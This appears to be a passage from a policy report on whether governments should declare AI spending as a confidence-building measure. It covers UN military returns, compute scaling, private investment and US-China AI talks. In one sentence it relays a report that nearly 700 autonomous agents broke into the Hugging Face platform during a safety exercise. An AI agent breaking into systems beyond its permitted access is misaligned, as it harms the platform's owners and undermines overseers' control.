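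The UN accepts a single figure for military spending, but a single figure would be much less useful for AI. States A and B would report 400 million and 105 million dollars, and nobody could tell that they were running the same programme. Separate lines for staff, equipment and rent would be enough for readers to correct most of the difference.

### Adding AI to the military report

Governments could declare AI spending in the remarks of their UN military returns, which would avoid the need for a new form. UNODA has asked them to do this for military space programmes since 2015, according to the United Nations' *Transparency and confidence-building measures in outer space activities* (2017), a report by the Secretary-General. UNODA also asked governments to explain the figures, for instance by giving space spending as a share of GDP. By February 2017, no state had provided any of this information.

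UNODA encouraged the experts then reviewing the military report to consider how to include space spending in it. The experts did not change the form, so the request remained an invitation to add a remark. UNODA repeated the invitation in its note for the 2025 round (UNODA, 2025) and again in February 2026.

The invitation to declare military space spending still seems to have drawn little response. None of the remarks in the United Nations report of July 2025 mentioned space. France, Germany, Italy, Israel and Japan all have military satellites and filed returns. Germany and Japan also wrote remarks, but about other matters. The United States, which has the largest military space programme, filed a simplified return in April 2024, on a form with no separate column for space forces. A government may have declared its space spending in one of the rounds between 2017 and 2025, but governments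 have clearly not made a habit of it.

Secrecy probably explains part of this, but the request was also vague. UNODA's notes do not define military space spending or explain how to divide the cost of a satellite that serves both soldiers and weather forecasters. A similar request for AI spending would have the same faults, and AI is harder to separate from other spending than satellites are.

A dedicated line might work better than a remark. Most governments that filed itemized standardized forms in 2025 gave a figure for military pensions, which have their own line. The comparison is imperfect because pensions are less sensitive than satellites and far more countries pay them. Still, an official filling in a form has to decide what to do about a blank line, but could easily overlook one sentence in a three-page diplomatic note.

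A line for AI in the military report would leave out civilian programmes, so it could not replace a separate AI form. If governments used both, the AI form would need an entry for spending already declared in the military report. Otherwise, anyone who added the two reports together would count that spending twice.

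## What declared AI spending would tell other states

Even if governments settled the accounting and filed honest returns every year, a leading AI country's declaration that it spent 2 billion dollars on frontier AI would do little to help a neighbour decide whether to worry. In 2026, spending in these countries does not buy a fairly predictable amount of capability, and most of their AI work does not appear in government accounts. The case for declaring depends more on how little it costs and on the questions that a published figure allows other states to ask.

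### The case for declaring

Governments already hold most of the raw figures, so they could declare AI spending without admitting foreign inspectors. Money for a state AI programme passes through a finance ministry, and in many countries a legislature votes on it. Few budgets have an AI heading, so officials would have to identify the relevant spending, but they could start with programmes costing more than, say, 100 million dollars.

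Domestic scrutiny can also make a declared figure more believable. *The Security We Need*, the United Nations Secretary-General's study of military spending, recommends that states share spending information to reduce miscalculation and encourage restraint. It also calls for audits and parliamentary oversight of defence budgets. If auditors check a government's AI budget, the government would have to mislead them as well as other states to falsify its declared spending. Audits add little assurance in a country where auditors answer to the people they audit.

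A total also reveals few technical secrets. It doesn't show how a model works, what data went into it or where it fails. But if a country has only one large programme, the total is that programme's budget, and a sudden rise could show when a new project began.

The figures would probably be most useful when they change suddenly. If a state's declared AI spending rises from $500 million to $1.5 billion in a year, the state may have bought a computing centre, relabelled old programmes or started a crash military project. A neighbour can ask which. The government can point to the new computing centre, or give a vague answer that is itself a reason for concern. But this works only if the two governments have a forum to discuss it.

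States could begin declaring AI spending before they agree on any limits. Puscas describes a May 2024 workshop for diplomats where participants thought confidence-building measures could open a dialogue before anyone regulates AI. Some worried that AI has no agreed definition, and others replied that states had developed measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. That reply is less convincing for spending, because governments need a shared definition of AI to compare their totals, whereas they can use a hotline without one.

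The definition of AI may also shift. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that people tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works. If budget officials did the same, a country's declared AI spending would fall as its systems matured and its forces came to rely on them.

### From money to capability

A state spends money on chips, the chips perform calculations, and engineers use those calculations to train and run models. Each step makes the budget a less reliable guide to what the finished system can do.

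More computing reliably improves a model. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as they used more computing to train it, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing. Doubling the computing cut the error by about 3 per cent, and increasing it tenfold cut the error by about 11 per cent. A state that doubled its budget would therefore get a better model, but not one twice as good. Prediction error also doesn't translate directly into useful skills, so an analyst couldn't use the formula to work out what the better model could do.

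Two teams can also get different results from the same amount of computing. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with as much computing as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on about four times as much text. It scored about 7 percentage points higher on a broad test of knowledge. If two governments had paid for these models, their computing bills would have looked the same.

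Better methods also reduce the computing needed to repeat old results. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a state that started two years after its rival could match the rival's original model with an eighth of the computing. Halving times from five to 14 months are plausible, so the reduction over two years could be anywhere from threefold to 28-fold.

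The price of running a finished model has fallen even faster in some cases. Stanford's AI index for 2025 tracked the price of the cheapest models that matched GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, on a common test. It fell from 20 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A ministry with a constant budget could have processed nearly 300 times as much text by the end of that period while declaring the same spending. Prices for the newest models have not fallen in the same way, because developers keep replacing them with larger or more capable ones.

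A low figure may not reassure other states. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model had cost about 5.6 million dollars at assumed chip rental prices. The company said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people took it for the whole cost. The next month, after DeepSeek released a reasoning model based on V3, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly 600 billion dollars of market value in a day. Defence ministries may react less sharply than investors, but they could also read a rival's small budget as evidence that it gets more for its money.

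Some of the most dangerous uses of AI might cost very little. Horowitz argues that a nuclear-armed state is more likely to take risks with AI if it doubts that its weapons would survive an enemy's first strike. Such a state could add a poorly tested model to its missile-warning system for a few million dollars. That would barely change its declared AI spending, but other governments would want to know about it more than about almost anything else in the budget.

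Spending is a better guide to what a state probably can't do than to what it can. A government that spends $5 million a year on AI is unlikely to be training a frontier model from scratch, though it could be adapting one that somebody else built. Several years of figures would also show whether a programme was growing, if readers allowed for falling prices.

### Budgets, computing totals and project lists

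Governments could declare something other than money. They could give the total computing capacity they own or rent, or list their main AI projects.

| Declaration | What other states would learn | What they still wouldn't know | Why a government might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | The scale of the state's effort and any sudden change | How much computing the money bought, and for what | The total could expose the cost of a secret programme |
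| Computing total | The largest model the state could train with its own resources | What the machines are running, and how well | Rivals could judge whether their export controls work |
| Project list | What the government is trying to build | The size of each project, unless the list includes amounts | The list could reveal military plans |

A rough calculation shows how much each would help. Suppose a state declares that it bought 1 billion dollars of AI chips, and a rival wants to estimate the computing behind the state's largest model. The rival is unsure about four things, and the ranges here are invented:

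- Each chip may have cost between 25,000 and 50,000 dollars, so the number of chips is uncertain by a factor of 2.
- Engineers may have used a quarter of the chips for the model or all of them, a factor of 4.
- They may have achieved between 30 and 45 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, a factor of 1.5.
- Their methods may differ by a year's progress, a factor of about 2.8 if the computing needed halves every eight months.

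Multiplying these together gives a highest estimate about 34 times the lowest. If the state also declared its computing capacity, the price of chips would no longer matter and the ratio would fall to 17. If it instead published a project list with each project's share of the machines, the ratio would be 8.5. If it did both, the ratio would be about 4. The extremes are unlikely to coincide, but a rival that knew only the budget would still have to guess a lot.

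Computing capacity is also the figure that some governments have most reason to hide. The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If China declared all the computing it owned and rented, Washington could see how well its restrictions were working and where to tighten them. A Chinese budget figure would reveal less, because outsiders wouldn't know what prices China had paid.

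Project lists have a precedent in the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members, Puscas notes, exchange data on research centres and laboratories and on their national biological defence programmes. States could similarly list AI projects, such as a hospital project, a satellite-imaging project and a missile-warning project, without revealing how any of them worked. A neighbouring state would care far more about the missile-warning project than the hospital project, whatever each cost.

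A short list of a state's largest and most sensitive AI projects, with the computing each one used, would reassure other states more than a budget, but it would be much harder to get. Although a budget is a poor substitute for that list, it is a reasonable place to start if governments use it to begin asking about projects.

### Companies spend most of the money

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems spend far more on AI than governments do. In January 2026 Meta told investors it expected capital spending of 115 to 135 billion dollars that year, much of it for data centres and AI. Even the lower figure is about 27 times the 4.2 billion dollars that American agencies estimated for AI research in fiscal year 2025, and more than eight times the 13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026.

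Meta's figure includes buildings and equipment for its ordinary business, and the government's research total omits AI that agencies buy and use. But no plausible correction for these differences would close a gap that large, and Meta is only one of several companies investing on this scale.

A report limited to state spending could rank countries in the wrong order. Suppose country A's government spends 5 billion dollars on AI and its companies spend 300 billion, while country B's government spends 20 billion and its companies 60 billion. B would report four times as much spending as A, even though A's total, including companies, is almost four times B's. The United States and China could differ in this way, because the Chinese state puts large sums into AI companies through its investment funds.

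Company spending matters to foreign governments because a state may be able to use the results. An army could pay $200 million for access to a model that cost a company billions to develop. The contract would appear in the return, but other states would greatly underestimate the capability the army gained if they judged it by the price.

Some of the incidents that worry governments have also come from companies. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise. Even a complete declaration of US government spending would not have warned other countries of this.

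Governments could add a line for private investment, but they would first have to collect the figures. Listed companies publish their capital spending but usually don't separate out AI. Reporting AI accidents would raise the same problem. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would each need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents before they could notify each other. Those rules seem easier to justify to companies than rules on disclosing investment plans, because competitors would like to see the plans.

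This objection applies more strongly to a general report on AI spending than to one limited to military and security programmes. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies also pay for work that no company would do on its own, and foreign governments may especially fear that work. The narrower report would be easier to interpret, because it would not be presented as a measure of the whole country's AI effort. It would also cover the spending that governments most want to keep secret.

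### Secret programmes and honest mistakes

A government that wants to hide an AI programme can leave it out of its return. States do this with weapons too, but other countries can photograph ships and count aircraft on runways. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Washington research centre CNAS, that military power would become harder to judge as it moved into software. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show whether it is training a military model or running a shopping site, so other states would have little evidence to challenge a false return.

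A falsely low spending return is most dangerous if another government acts on it. CNAS notes that a country that cut its military AI investment because it believed its rivals were following a code of conduct would be exposed if they cheated. A country that relied on such a return could be exposed in the same way. Governments should therefore treat low figures with some caution, which limits how much those figures can reassure them.

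Mistakes could also do harm, because other states can't easily tell an error from a lie. Puscas found that states file the Biological Weapons Convention's forms rarely and inconsistently, and that unwillingness is a bigger and more persistent obstacle than lack of staff. The forms they do file may conflict with public information about their laboratories, sometimes because officials ran short of time or agencies failed to coordinate. AI spending is likely to involve more ministries than biological defence does, so errors would be common.

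Puscas also reproduces questions that the UN's 2013 group of space experts devised for testing any such measure, including who could confirm that a state had carried it out, and how. Anyone with the right sensors can confirm a notified rocket launch, but only the government's own auditors could confirm its AI spending.

Still, a government that lies about its spending has to keep each year's return consistent with earlier returns and with the budget documents it publishes at home, and a single leak could discredit the whole series. This might deter a government that valued its reputation for openness. A government with more to hide could decline to report, and in a voluntary system few people would notice.

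### Totals as targets

Published figures can also encourage states to spend more. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest 500 billion dollars in American AI infrastructure over four years. The next month President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in France, most of it private, and called it the French equivalent of Stargate. The European Commission announced its 200-billion-euro InvestAI initiative within days.

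All of these were announcements designed to attract attention, whereas a budget return is a dull document that appears after the money has been spent. But newspapers would turn an annual table of AI spending into a ranking, and a ministry that wanted a larger budget could point to the countries ranked above its own.

Ministries can already cite less reliable figures for a rival's AI spending, such as the early claims about China that far exceeded CSET's later estimate. Those claims would have been harder to make if China had published a credible figure. Declared totals could therefore reduce competition where rumours exaggerate a rival's spending, and increase it where the true figure is higher than people thought.

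Governments could avoid some of the publicity by exchanging figures privately, as members of the OSCE do with their defence budgets. CNAS makes a similar point about military talks, where officials can send a message to one government without trying to impress voters at home. But legislators, journalists and researchers could then no longer check the figures, and their scrutiny is one of the main reasons to believe them.

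### What AI confidence-building proposals ask for

None of the main proposals for AI confidence-building measures from 2021 to 2026 appears to include declarations of government spending on AI. The proposals mostly concern how states test and use AI and how they talk about accidents.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested talks between academics, a code of conduct, more openness about how militaries test AI, and visible markings on autonomous vehicles. They also proposed an agreement on encounters between autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. They came closest to addressing spending when they suggested direct military talks, in which each side could ask about investments that might threaten stability, such as automation in nuclear operations. Those questions would be private and would concern particular projects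 rather than yearly totals. Horowitz and Scharre described military spending on AI as relatively modest at the time and thought talk of an arms race was overblown, which may be why they did not focus more on budgets.

Puscas began a project on the subject at UNIDIR in 2022. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) mapped the dangers, and in 2024 she published a list of possible measures for states to discuss. The list includes national AI strategies, common definitions for AI safety, legal reviews of weapons that use AI, military exchanges on doctrine, shared testing practices and a UN group of experts. It does not include declaring AI spending, although the same study lists the exchange of information on major military space spending as an existing measure, which could have served as a model.

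Romansky's *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents confidence-building as a way forward while global talks on military AI are deadlocked. *Trust by Design* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, calls for such measures between states, notably the United States and China, the two largest AI powers.

Miotto argues in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states inside and outside the OSCE should use the Vienna Document as a basis for measures on military AI. The document is the most natural starting point for a spending declaration because it already requires members to exchange defence plans and budgets. They could in principle add an AI line to an existing return, though Russia has stopped taking part.

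In 2026, Horowitz still favoured dialogue, shared norms and an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. He added possible agreements on keeping humans involved in nuclear early warning. He also considers the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy a confidence-building measure. Sixty countries have endorsed it.

It makes sense that these proposals neglect spending, because they mainly address the risk that an AI system will malfunction or that one side will misread what it does. A phone call can help within minutes in such cases, while a spending report arrives months after the year has ended. Spending figures address a slower danger, in which states arm because they overestimate one another. Work on AI has paid less attention to that danger.

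The UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters has followed the same pattern. According to the United Nations, the Board's possible measures for military AI include:

- sharing information;
- common standards for testing and evaluation;
- structured dialogues on confidence-building;
- help for states with less technical capacity.

For emerging technologies in general, the Board also suggests voluntary transparency declarations, notification of incidents, communication channels and common terminology. The declarations could include spending, but the Board doesn't mention this. It hasn't settled whether AI measures should deal with safety, security or both, whom they should apply to and what they should prevent. It wants better ways to build trust between states and companies, and any useful account of AI spending would need them.

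The Board also concluded that transparency is no longer enough by itself to hold states to account, contrary to an assumption behind all spending reports. One reason it gave is that governments now fight over narratives and information as well as territory. A government could learn from a rival's AI budget, but it could just as easily quote the budget out of context.

### The United States and China

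The most prominent recent step came in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. He and Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the American side calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to share.

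In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their AI dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the result differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish basic safeguards but did not specify them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It reported that China had promised greater cooperation on AI in its official summary, and that the United States had not yet published its own. Until the two governments release a text, it is safer to treat the guardrails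 as an intention.

None of these accounts mentions declarations of spending, computing or projects. If the two governments ever exchanged AI budgets, they could still use the dialogue to ask about a sudden rise in each other's spending. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks dialogue could build confidence but told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Reporting spending would mean disclosing something every year, whereas each side would use an incident channel to disclose something only after an accident, when both have an urgent reason to talk.
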